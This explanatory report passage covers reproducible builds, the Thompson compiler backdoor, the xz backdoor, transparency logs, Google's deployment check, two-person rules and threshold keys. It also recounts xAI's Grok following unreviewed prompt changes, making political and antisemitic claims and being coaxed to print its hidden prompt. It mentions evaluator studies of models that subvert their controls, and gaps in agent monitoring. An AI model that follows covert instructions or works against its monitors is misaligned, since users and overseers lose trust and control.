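In May 2026, Levsen counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. The release team's rule relies mainly on reproduce.debian.net, which is part of the Debian effort, so the rule by itself gives outsiders no independent check. Levsen asked the audience to set up more services, and asked whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him.

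An ordinary Debian computer does not consult the rebuilders before installing a package. Its installer, apt, checks that the package has a valid chain of signatures from Debian, and will install it even if every rebuilder has failed to reproduce it. The rebuilders can warn users, but users have to see the warning and act on it.

This matters most when an operator targets one person. Suppose a court orders Debian's administrators to sign a doctored package and serve it to one address. The public archive still holds the unmodified file, and all the rebuilders confirm that one. The victim's apt installs the doctored version because its Debian signature is genuine, and nobody else receives a copy to compare.

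An add-on for apt called repro-threshold would stop this. As kpcyrd (2025) explained in *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, the user picks a set of rebuilders and a threshold, and apt installs a package only if at least that many of them have signed a statement that they reproduced it. The user, not the project's leadership, appoints this k-of-n quorum. No rebuilder would have produced the doctored file, so apt would not have installed it on the victim's machine. According to the tool's documentation, *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, the user trusts that no group of the chosen rebuilders large enough to meet the threshold will collude. The rebuilders also learn which packages the user is interested in.

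Hardly anyone can run such a policy without exceptions yet. According to its documentation, the tool is very experimental, and a computer with only reproducible packages is not practical at present. Users therefore keep a list of packages to trust blindly, which usually includes the Linux kernel, the program that controls everything else on the machine. Running without exceptions is becoming more practical, however. On the example system in Levsen's slides, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible. In June 2026, kpcyrd found that a minimal image of Debian unstable had become 100% reproducible, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). On Android, the app store client Neo Store can already restrict itself to reproducible apps.

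### A compiler that hides its own tampering

Every rebuild relies on a compiler, which is itself a binary that somebody compiled. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how an attacker could exploit this in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. The attacker first adds two instructions to a compiler's source code. One makes the compiler insert a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The other makes it insert both instructions whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker builds this version once and then deletes the additions from the source.

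The source is now clean, but the compiler binary still contains both instructions. When somebody uses it to compile the clean source, it inserts them into the new compiler, which will do the same to the next one. Reading the source will not reveal the backdoor. Rebuilding will not reveal it either if all the rebuilders use descendants of the same compiler, because they will all produce the same infected file and their hashes will match.

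Thompson built a prototype, but few people have documented working examples since, and it was unclear how long such a backdoor would last. The compiler has to recognise its own source code, so a large rewrite of that code could accidentally remove the backdoor. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack without that limitation. The NixOS distribution builds everything from a set of about twenty ready-made programs, and the researchers tampered with one of these, a routine tool rather than a compiler. The tool worked on finished binaries, so it did not need to recognise any source code. From unmodified source code, the build then produced a complete graphical installer in which almost every program carried the researchers' harmless marker.

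David A. Wheeler developed the best-known reply, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a later dissertation. It needs a second compiler from an unrelated origin. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code S and the unrelated compiler T, and write A(S) for the binary that A produces from S. The tester goes through these steps:

1. Compile S with both compilers, which gives A(S) and T(S). These files will differ, because A and T choose different machine instructions. But if both compilers are honest, the two files are versions of the same program and behave identically.
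2. Use each of the new compilers to compile S again. Since they behave identically, they should now produce the same file, bit for bit.
3. Compare the two results. If A carries Thompson's backdoor, the branch that began with A will contain it and the branch that began with T will not, so the hashes will differ.

The test works only if the compiler builds reproducibly, since otherwise a stray timestamp would look like a backdoor. T can have bugs and even backdoors, as long as it has no backdoor that recognises S and makes the same change to it as A does. The Debian Wiki describes a proposal by Debian's developers to run the test with GCC and Clang, the two main open compilers. These two may not be unrelated, because people have often used GCC to compile Clang, and an old infection could have travelled from one to the other. Huberdeau's recent master's thesis presents pnut, a C compiler less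 closely related to them, which can build itself using only readable source code and any standard command shell. Many people have written such shells independently, and an attacker would have had to infect all of them.

The other reply is to start from a program so small that a person can check it by hand. Debian's rebuilders use older Debian binaries, which were built with still older ones. Josefsson argues in *On Binary Distribution Rebuilds* that following this chain back would mean rebuilding packages more than twenty years old, many of which can no longer be built or legally distributed. GNU Guix, another distribution, stopped relying on such a chain in 2023. Its builds now start from a 357-byte program that does little more than turn typed hexadecimal digits into machine code. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and after many steps the process produces a simple C compiler,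 then an old version of GCC, then a current one.

A patient reader can verify 357 bytes in an afternoon. Anyone can also inspect the long series of source files that follows, though far fewer people have read them than have used the result. The process also has to run on an existing computer, usually under an existing kernel, and someone could have tampered with either. For most users, the remaining risk is probably small compared with the risk that an attacker puts a backdoor in the source, which is easier than subverting a compiler and which none of the tests described so far would detect.

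### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. The cause was a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. Debian and some other distributions had modified their remote-login server, and the change made it load xz. On those systems, anyone with a particular secret key could have run commands on the machine without logging in. The backdoor had already reached Debian's testing and unstable collections, but not its stable release.

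The attacker had split the backdoor between two places. The malicious code itself was in the project's public source repository, disguised as two compressed files for testing the library. Such files normally look like noise, and some are deliberately damaged, so a reviewer had no reason to object. The files did nothing until a few lines in a build script unpacked them and inserted the code into the library during compilation. The attacker put that script only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that distributions download.

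Debian's rebuilders start from the xz release archive. They would have compiled the same source, run the same script and got the same infected library, so xz would have passed as reproducible. Checking the archive's signature would not have helped either, because an authorised maintainer had signed it.

Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the extra lines, and building the library from the repository would have produced a clean copy. But differences were normal, because release archives for projects like xz routinely contained generated files that were not in the repository. Some Debian packagers did check archives against repositories, and some of them assumed that everybody did.

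Debian has begun to automate such checks. In March 2026 Giraud posted the project's notice of debaudit, a service by Lucas Nussbaum that compares Debian's source packages with their supposed origins. In January, a developer wrote in the mailing-list thread *Include git commit id and git tree id in changes files when uploading?* (2026) that about 8% of the upstream archives in Debian unstable could not be matched with the originals and needed manual review. Matching every archive would still not have exposed the malicious code in xz, because Debian had faithfully copied an archive that was malicious at its origin. The archive has to be compared with the repository's history, which is difficult. Li and colleagues found that the version labels in the repositories of 2,984 Python packages led to the right source for only 85% of releases. Their tool, which matches the contents of files instead,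 cut the remaining work from over 10 million commits (recorded changes) to under 65,000.

None of these checks addresses how the attacker became a maintainer. An account named Jia Tan sent its first small, useful patches in late 2021. Lasse Collin, who had maintained xz for years as an unpaid volunteer, was slow to deal with contributions. In the spring of 2022, other accounts with little history elsewhere complained on the project's mailing list and urged Collin to hand the project over to somebody with more time. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan was already helping. By early 2023, Jia Tan could change the repository directly and publish releases.

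The first infected release came in February 2024, after a year of ordinary maintenance. New accounts then pressed distributions to adopt it. The complaints and the long preparation look like the work of an organised group, although nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

The xz attacker was an insider who had been given genuine credentials. Requiring two maintainers to approve each release might have helped, but xz barely had two, and one of them was the attacker.

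### Logs of software releases

Rebuilding shows whether a binary matches its source, but two people who ask for the same version could still receive different files. A public log of releases addresses this danger. Programs written in Go, a language developed at Google, use such a log heavily because they download other people's source code, in units called modules, directly from hosting sites such as GitHub. A module's author could move the label "version 1.2" to different code after reviewers had checked the original, or the hosting site could serve one customer a special copy.

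Google has run the Go checksum database, a public log of hashes for public Go modules, since 2019. When someone first requests a version of a module, the database's operator fetches it and logs its name, version number and hash. From then on, Go's tools on every developer's machine compare what they download with the logged hash and, unlike apt, stop with an error by default if the two differ. They also check the log with Merkle proofs, as auditors do for certificate logs. A developer can switch the check off with one setting, and companies routinely exempt their private code.

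The log proves that everyone gets the same file as the first person who requested it, whatever that file contains. In February 2025 the security company Socket reported a module that imitated a popular database package. Its author had published a version with a backdoor in 2021, waited for Google's servers to store it, and then moved the version's label on GitHub to clean code. Anyone who inspected the module on GitHub after that saw only the clean code, while Go's tools kept delivering the malicious version, with a matching hash, for more than three years.

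Sigstore, which the Linux Foundation launched in 2021, logs who signed a file. It spares developers from guarding a secret key for years. A developer, or an automated build service, logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key for about ten minutes. The developer signs the file and deletes the key. A public log records the signature, the certificate and the file's hash. A user can then check that the expected account signed the file while the certificate was valid.

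Unlike Go's log, Sigstore's allows more than one file per version, so a developer under pressure could validly sign a special copy for one victim. But if the victim's software requires a log entry, the special copy leaves a public trace, which anyone watching that account's entries could question. The log also lets developers discover signatures that somebody else made in their name. With xz, it would have shown only that Jia Tan, an authorised maintainer, had signed the release.

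A signature from a build service also requires users to trust that service. Bastin and Galowicz's DevGuard project, which signs its software through Sigstore, therefore builds each release on two separate platforms, GitHub's and one hosted on German government infrastructure, and checks that the hashes match. They argue that this protects against a tampered build better than a signed record of where the build took place. Since 2023, Go's developers have combined the two methods for the language's own compiler. Anyone can rebuild the compiler and get an identical file, and the checksum database holds the hash that every user should see.

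Debian has rebuilders but no transparency log. Levsen asked developers of such logs for help in an October 2025 talk, and knew of no other distribution with a public effort of this kind. As of May 2026, logging was still listed as future work. In the court order example, a log would not stop Debian's administrators from signing the doctored package. But if apt refused any package missing from the log, the administrators would have to publish the doctored package's hash there, and the rebuilders would find an entry they could not reproduce.

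## Review gates inside one company: Google's deployment check and xAI's Grok prompts

Large companies, unlike the xz project, have enough staff for a two-person rule, and many require a second person to approve every change before it reaches users. Google enforces the rule with a system that blocks unapproved software from starting on its more sensitive services. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also had a review process, but somebody got around it in May 2025. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions with claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

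### How a change reaches Google's servers

Google runs its services on Borg, which assigns programs to machines in its data centres. Each program comes in a container, which packages it with whatever it needs to run. According to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), Google starts more than 4 billion containers a week. Before starting a container, Borg consults a check called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB).

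Google Cloud last updated its public description of BAB in May 2024 and warns that the systems may change. BAB is meant to stop any employee acting alone from reaching user data without authorisation, whether the employee is malicious, has had an account stolen or was given access by mistake.

Most of Google's source code sits in one central repository. An engineer who wants to change it needs approval from at least one other engineer, and the owners of the affected system must agree to the change.

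A build system then compiles the code in an environment that the engineer cannot interfere with. Along with the binary, it produces provenance, a signed certificate that lists the source code, the other components, the build settings and the binary's hash. Google calls this a verifiable build. It need not be reproducible, because whoever relies on the certificate trusts the build system that signed it instead of repeating the compilation.

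Next, someone has to start the new version. Every Google service has an identity, which its programs use when they request data from other services. Only the staff who run Calendar can start programs under Calendar's identity, and even then Borg's central controller first checks with BAB that the container meets Calendar's policy. Unless it does, the controller will not issue the cryptographic credentials that the program needs to prove its identity.

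By default, a policy requires that the code come from a specified place in the repository and that the provenance link the container to readable source code. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months. Any launch settings must have gone through the same review as the code. Otherwise an engineer could start an approved program with options that pointed it at somebody else's data.

BAB can also monitor without blocking. At least once a day, it checks whether running programs still comply with the latest version of their policies, and it notifies a service's owners of any violation. In rare cases, a service with an adequate justification may opt out of the check at launch and rely on this monitoring alone. Lees and Chuvakin write that Google began with a dry-run mode, which recorded violations but let the software run. This avoided disruption, but the operations team spent more time fixing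 problems than preventing them. New projects now usually move to enforcement after a short dry run to confirm that the rules are correct.

In an emergency, such as a service outage, a developer can add a "break-glass" flag that makes Borg run unreviewed code. The developer must give a reason. BAB logs the details with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. The flag also works when BAB itself has failed, since a fault in the check could otherwise block the repair.

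Google has since put BAB's main ideas into Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification that other organisations can use to secure the path from source code to finished software.

### What stops an engineer but not the company

Suppose the Calendar engineer wants to read a stranger's appointments. A program built on a laptop has no provenance, so Borg will not start it under Calendar's identity. An approved program with altered settings also fails the check. The engineer could try to loosen Calendar's policy, but that requires a code change, which someone else has to review.

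The emergency flag would let the program run, at least for a while, but two teams would receive a notice, which should deter an employee more than a thief.

A less conspicuous way to get around the check is through the reviewer, who may be in on the plan or may approve a long change without reading it closely. Thieves have stolen large sums in cryptocurrency by deceiving the people who had to approve the payments. Code from outside Google is another weakness, because Google often lacks the same review controls over every change that outsiders made to it. Engineers who import such code check that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but a version check would not have caught the infected release of xz, which was the latest at the time.

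Some of Google's own code also runs without ordinary review. Engineers who develop machine-learning models or analyse fast-changing data change their code too often for a colleague to approve every version before it runs. Google Cloud mentions "alternative controls" for these cases but doesn't describe them. Services that handle no sensitive data may have looser policies, and a few policies turn BAB off.

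Google's leadership can bypass BAB by instructing both engineers, as it could with any two-person rule among its own staff. It can also approve an exception or instruct the people who maintain BAB. Lees and Chuvakin recommend that one central team control the path to production so that it can enforce policies for everyone. This is sensible against rogue employees, but the leadership then needs to instruct only one team.

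The two-person rule still makes secret changes harder for the leadership, because they need the cooperation of several employees, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. How much protection this gives depends on the staff and on how the company treats people who object. Outsiders cannot see which services comply, because Google shares that data only internally, and they cannot confirm that BAB works as described. Google built BAB to guard against what it calls insider risk, and it offers little protection to a customer who is worried about Google itself.

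### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A company can change how its chatbot behaves without changing the software, by editing the system prompt. This text is placed before every conversation and gives the chatbot instructions on matters such as tone and sources. Adding one sentence to it can affect the answers every user gets. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, notes that users normally do not see this text.

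In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's prompt. It told Grok to ignore all sources that mention Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

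xAI removed the instruction once people had pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should. This is half right. xAI had chosen not to hide its prompts, so users could get Grok to recite them, and that is why the change came to light. But a single employee had been able to alter what Grok told the public, and no colleague had to agree first.

The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok's reply bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked, even when the question was about why business software is hard to replace. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. By then xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it acknowledged that somebody had "circumvented" it.

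xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify a prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed.

The company did not say who had made the change or how. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI also did not explain how the change at first went unnoticed. Without these details, outsiders cannot judge whether the promised checks address the cause. If an employee could edit the running prompt directly, nothing enforced the review, and xAI needed something like BAB that blocks unreviewed text. If a colleague approved the change without reading it, such a gate would have let it through. If somebody senior ordered it, neither more careful reviewers nor a stricter gate would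 have helped much. Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa, and a *Rolling Stone* writer asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee. A chatbot's answer cannot settle that, and xAI published no evidence either way.

### Comparing the published prompts with the running ones

xAI did put prompts on GitHub that week. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with regular releases, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic had published those for its Claude apps since August 2024, but left out the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use.

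The published prompts made some of xAI's decisions visible. In July 2025 Grok was giving its surname as Hitler, apparently after finding the joke online. xAI's fix, which Willison (2025) quotes from the public repository, told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked", and that edit was also public.

The same month, Grok on X followed instructions that were missing from its published prompts. On 8 July it began posting antisemitic replies. xAI traced them to outdated code that had been active for 16 hours, and its account quoted instructions that the code had fed to the bot, including one to "tell it like it is" and not worry about offending the politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison looked for that sentence in the history of the published prompts and did not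 find it. He noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically as it went live.

Outsiders learned of the missing sentence only because xAI quoted it. They may be unable to determine a prompt on their own. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month, reported that it refused to reveal its prompt. This looked like a change of policy, because Babuschkin had written in a February post, which has since disappeared, that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected. Then another user got Heavy to print what seemed to be the prompt, which suggested that a display fault had hidden it. Willison added that Heavy might instead have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search, and concluded that it was impossible to tell.

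xAI seems to have stopped publishing its prompts since then. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated snapshot from about a year after xAI created the repository, lists the last change as six months old. Either the prompts had not changed in that time or xAI had stopped posting new ones. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products.

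### Why publication is not proof

Even a complete, promptly updated repository would not prove which prompt is running. Someone who downloads a program can compare its hash with a rebuilder's, but a chatbot user receives only answers. The company's server puts a prompt in front of the user's message, passes both to the model and sends back the reply. The company could publish a prompt of 100 lines and run one of 101, because the server does not have to use the published file, even if that file is authentic and has an unbroken history.

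Users can still ask the chatbot to recite its prompt, as they did in February. A recited line that is missing from the published file is a reason to investigate, although models sometimes make text up. Users can learn much less from a perfect match, because an unpublished line could tell the model to recite only the published ones. The company could also run the published prompt for most people and a different one for a few, much like a log operator presenting a split view.

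Attestation could close much of this gap. The server's signed measurement would have to include the prompt, and the user's device would send a message only if the measurement matched the published values. Apple's Private Cloud Compute attests its server software in roughly this way. xAI did not promise attestation in its May statement. The measurement would also have to cover everything else that can add instructions, because the July problem came from code that ran before the model received anything.

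*AISPA* instead proposes that developers submit each system prompt to independent auditors before deployment. The auditors would check it for problems such as manipulation and conflicts of interest but keep the text confidential, because a public prompt can help attackers and reveal design choices to competitors. The February instruction, which shielded xAI's owner from criticism, would presumably have failed such an audit. An outside auditor is also harder for a company's leadership to overrule than an employee. But the auditor, like a reader on GitHub, sees only the text that the company provides, and without attestation the company could run a different prompt.

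### Two people for the model weights

Anthropic uses the two-person rule to help prevent theft of its models. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. According to a May 2025 report from Anthropic, an employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

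This is one of more than 100 security controls. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. For example, if a model were one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying it out would take about 28 hours, which might give someone time to notice. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and expected eventually to set them low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects the weights, and uses the SLSA framework to check signatures on the software it builds.

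In the report, Anthropic promised strong protection against "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to the systems that process the weights. It put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, including everyone who can request temporary access. The two-person procedure makes theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic did not claim that its defences as a whole would stop them. It was also still working to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses.

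As at Google, the rule binds employees and not the company, and outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the procedure is in use.

### Assessors inside the building

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders observe them from the inside. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can follow decisions about training and deployment, talk to staff and verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They do not approve anything, so they cannot block a change as a reviewer can, but they may be able to expose a broken promise that the company's own staff would have kept quiet about.

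The first team with such access at Anthropic came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

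On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

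METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. As with a deletion from a tamper-evident log, readers can see that something is missing. They also know roughly what it concerned, but they cannot check whether it supports METR's conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers also rely on its judgement about which one is right.

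OpenAI's scheme is narrower. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo has a team of six there for four months, investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors.

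In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of that promise. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's more specific complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo could complain because it had insisted on what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

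Outsiders with enough access can find problems. In October 2026, for example, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. It is less clear that outsiders can hold a company to its rules. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

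That criticism dates from September, before Anthropic had announced METR's terms, and the ban on vetoes addresses part of it. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But it acknowledges that the field has no standards yet for access or reporting, and no settled system of funding. Under a joint plan, Anthropic and Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

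Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. But Anthropic could end METR's access, although METR would probably make that public.

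## Keys divided among several people: the internet's root key and a cryptographers' election

A company's leadership can override a two-person rule because it employs both people. It has less power over people who work elsewhere, especially if each holds part of a cryptographic key that nobody can use without them. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for academic cryptographers, divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees. Since 2010, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has involved outside volunteers in using the key that secures the whole naming system.

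### Splitting a key

Secret sharing divides a secret among several people so that any k of them can recover it, while k−1 of them learn nothing about it. Cutting a password in half doesn't achieve this, because each holder then knows half of it. The best-known method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, encodes the secret in a curve and gives each holder a point on it. For a 2-of-3 rule, the curve is a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line.

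Suppose the secret is 9 and numbers wrap around at 11, as hours do at 12. Somebody picks a random slope, say 4, and gives each holder one point on the line 9 + 4x:

```
holder 1:   9 + 4×1 = 13 → 2
holder 2:   9 + 4×2 = 17 → 6
holder 3:   9 + 4×3 = 21 → 10
```

Together, holders 1 and 2 can see that the line rises by 4 at each step. One step back from 2 is −2, which wraps around to 9. Holder 1 alone has the number 2, which fits any of the eleven possible secrets, each with a different slope. A 3-of-n rule uses a parabola, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves.

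Whoever deals out the shares knows the secret, and so does whoever puts them back together. Threshold decryption removes both weaknesses, because the holders create the key jointly and use it without ever assembling it. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, describe the simple version in Helios, the online voting system that the IACR uses, where every trustee must take part. In this toy example numbers wrap around at 23:

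1. Three trustees pick the secret numbers 2, 3 and 4. Each publishes 2 raised to that power, which gives 4, 8 and 16. Anyone can multiply these to get the election's public key: 4 × 8 × 16 = 512 → 6.
2. A voter who wants to encrypt the number 3 picks a random number, say 5. The voter computes a mask from the public key, 6⁵ → 2, and posts two numbers: 2⁵ → 9, and the vote times the mask, 3 × 2 = 6.
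3. Each trustee raises the 9 to the power of their own secret, which gives 12, 16 and 6. Multiplied together, these make 1,152 → 2. That is the mask, and 6 ÷ 2 gives back the vote, 3.

If the third trustee has lost the secret, the other two can compute only 12 × 16 → 8, which does not reveal the mask. In an example this small, someone could try every possible secret, but real secrets are far too large for that.

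Trustees can also set a lower threshold, so that not all of them have to act. Three people around a table can each give a copy of their secret to the person on their left, so that any two of them hold all three secrets. In the general method, each trustee splits their secret into shares, which are points on a curve, and sends them to the others. This takes several rounds of private messages and much more code. The version in which everyone must act needs only about a dozen lines of Python, which an expert trustee can read on the spot. More complicated methods also leave more room for mistakes. Benaloh and colleagues show that, in one published protocol, two dishonest trustees out of three could secretly choose a key that one of them controlled alone, even though using the key was supposed to require all three.

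### Choosing k and n

A quorum can fail in two ways. If at least k holders are corrupt, they can use the key as they like, which amounts to capture. If more than n−k holders lose their parts, nobody can use the key, which is a lockout. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of being corrupt and a 2% chance of losing their part, independently of the others. For three holders the sums are:

```
3-of-3   capture:   0.02³                     = 0.0008%
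         lockout:   1 − 0.98³                 = 5.9%
2-of-3   capture:   3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³  = 0.12%
         lockout:   3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³  = 0.12%
```

Requiring two holders instead of three makes lockout about 50 times less likely and capture about 150 times more likely, but capture is very unlikely to begin with. The chance of lockout falls by 5.76 percentage points, and the chance of capture rises by 0.1176 percentage points. At these rates, the 3-of-3 rule is better only if capture would do more than 49 times as much harm as lockout.

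Adding holders can reduce both risks:

| Rule | Capture | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 2% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.026% | 0.0000065% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000065% | 0.026% |

These figures are too optimistic if the holders are likely to fail together, as signers did in several large cryptocurrency thefts. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, where ordinary citizens served as trustees. They used devices and software that others had set up for them. The election administrator controlled the safes that held the devices, and backup copies of the keys were in the same place. For a dishonest administrator, misusing the keys would have been much closer to defeating one safeguard than to winning the cooperation of a quorum of trustees.

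### The election that nobody could count

The IACR's three trustees were the members of its election committee. In November 2025, after a month of voting to fill seven posts, the trustee Moti Yung could not provide the third part of the decryption because he had lost his key. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, reposted the announcement in which the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said recovering the result was technically impossible.

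The association immediately started a new election. heise online's *WTF* reports that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the new result, and that all three would have to follow a set procedure for managing their keys. Turner, writing for the news site Digit, reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla took over for the repeat vote.

In a comment on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), Gary Sturgess objected that the new rule lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, agreed and suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead.

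The objection is correct, but the old rule also left the election open to sabotage. Under 3-of-3, a single trustee who disliked the likely winner could have voided the election by claiming to have lost a key, and nobody could have proved otherwise. There is no sign that this happened. Under 2-of-3, it would take two people. Colluding trustees could read individual ballots, which is serious, but a false result should not survive, because outsiders can check the count in such systems without knowing any secrets. It is hard to argue that the risk of exposed ballots in a professional society is 49 times as bad as repeating a month-long election. Robinson's 3-of-5 would have been better than 2-of-3 on both counts, if the association could find five suitable people.

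The IACR could also have kept the 3-of-3 rule and backed up the keys. UCLouvain, a Belgian university, did this in an earlier Helios election by saving each trustee's secret on several USB sticks. But each extra copy could be stolen. Benaloh and colleagues also point out that the public will probably blame a failed count on the organisers more than on a volunteer who lost a key. This gives the organisers a strong incentive to keep copies of every key as a precaution, and if they do, the quorum no longer protects anyone from them.

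### How ICANN uses the internet's root key

When someone opens a website, a server called a resolver looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS). A scheme called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let the resolver check that nobody has altered the answer. Signatures at each level confirm the keys of the level below, from the root down to ".org" and then to individual domains. The chain starts with a single key, the root key signing key (KSK), and resolvers store its public half. Anyone with the private half could sign a false version of the entire hierarchy, and resolvers would accept it.

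An ICANN affiliate called PTI operates the KSK. The company Verisign signs the root's data with a second key, and PTI uses the KSK to sign that key, normally for three months at a time. PTI does this in a "ceremony" at one of two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

The private key sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that can sign with a key while keeping it hidden. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to reach and activate it. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the room together. Two safe controllers then open the safes, one of which contains the HSM, while the other contains the smart cards that activate it. Each card is in a locked deposit box. Seven volunteers for each site, called crypto officers, keep the keys to these boxes at home, and three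 of them must come to the ceremony, take out their cards and insert them into the HSM. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) says that the officers must have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. (IANA is the name under which PTI does this work.)

PTI films the whole ceremony, an outside auditor watches, and anyone can follow the livestream with a copy of the script. ICANN then posts the recordings and other records online. Between ceremonies the HSM stays in a sealed, numbered bag, so the officers should be able to see at the next ceremony whether anyone has opened the bag.

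PTI says it chose these numbers so that, if 5% of the people involved were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to collude would be below one in a million. The officers alone do not meet that target, because the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about one in 266. If the plot also needs one dishonest controller from each of two pairs, the chance falls to one in 28,000. If it also needs a dishonest administrator and a dishonest witness, with one person in each post, the chance falls to one in 11 million.

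That calculation treats the staff as independent of one another, but only the officers and the holders of the recovery shares have to come from outside. If ICANN's management ordered the other four to take part, the officers would be the only check left, and the odds would return to one in 266. Management could also do without the officers, because their cards never leave the building. IANA's published policy sets the PIN of every card to 11223344, so only the boxes protect the cards, and a box can be drilled open. The officers would find the damage later, so the quorum is a real barrier to an intruder, but against ICANN itself it serves more to reveal tampering than to prevent it.

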